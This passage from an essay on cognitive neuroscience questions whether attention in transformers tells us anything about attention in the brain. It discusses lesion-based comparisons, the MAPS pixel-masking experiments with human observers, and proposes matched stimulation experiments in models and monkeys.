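The argument applies only at Marr's computational level, and even there it is weaker than it appears, because that level covers why a system computes something as well as what it computes. A brain selects at least partly because it can't process everything, while a transformer has already processed every word and uses its attention weights to determine what to combine. Selection is also very common. Spam filters and search engines select information that then has more influence, but few people would study them to learn how the frontal eye fields work.

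Biological and transformer attention can therefore share a function without sharing a mechanism. Findings about transformers can support conclusions about any system that selects information, but they can't show whether the brain uses something like queries and keys, or whether changing an attention head has the same consequences as changing neural gain.

### Changing the system instead of correlating it

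In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle give an example of how correlation can mislead. They used two statistical methods to predict activity in one person's fusiform face area from the activity of one layer of an image network. Both methods predicted the response to new pictures about equally well. For each method, they then lesioned the 1% of units it weighted most heavily and measured how much worse the network became at recognising each of 1,000 categories. The two patterns of damage had a correlation of only 0.149. The researchers therefore recommend lesions and similar interventions for comparing networks with brains.

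This example shows that two ways of linking a network to a brain can make equally good predictions but imply very different roles for the same units. It includes no lesion of the brain itself, so it can't show which link is right. The correlations between attention maps and brain scans could hide similar disagreements.

Behavioural experiments can also test what a system uses. In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Kashef Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) used methods that estimate how much each pixel influenced a network's decision. They kept only the highest-ranked pixels, showed people the results for a tenth of a second, and asked which of two objects they had seen. If people and the network use the same parts of a picture, people should still do well and should find roughly the same pictures hard as before.

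The second condition matters because people can identify altered pictures accurately without making the same errors as on the originals. When the researchers removed the background and left the whole object, people were 93% correct, but their pattern of errors across pictures had a correlation of only 0.38 with the pattern for the original pictures. When only the 5% of pixels chosen by the best network and method were visible, people were still 84% correct. An older technique, which reveals random patches to find out which parts of a picture people use, needed about 36,000 trials for 40 pictures. The new masks gave higher accuracy than that technique, but their advantage in matching the pattern of errors was not clearly significant (p = 0.07).

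This is a better test than comparing maps with gaze, because it changes what people can see and measures the effect. But it still scores success by a correlation across pictures, and it identifies the information people use without showing how they use it. The network that best matched people's behaviour was ConvNeXt, which has no attention heads, so a network can rely on similar parts of a picture to people without having an attention mechanism.

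To test for a shared algorithm, researchers would have to make corresponding changes in both systems. Moore and Armstrong's stimulation experiment suggests a way to do this. Researchers could raise the attention scores for one patch of a picture in a vision-language model, then measure how much better the model detects faint objects there and how much worse it does elsewhere as the number of competing objects grows. They could take the same measurements in monkeys during stimulation and compare the two curves. If settings fitted to one set of displays predicted both curves on new displays, that would be evidence for a common algorithm. If the model improved at one place without getting worse elsewhere, the two systems would differ in competition, which many neuroscientists consider central to attention.
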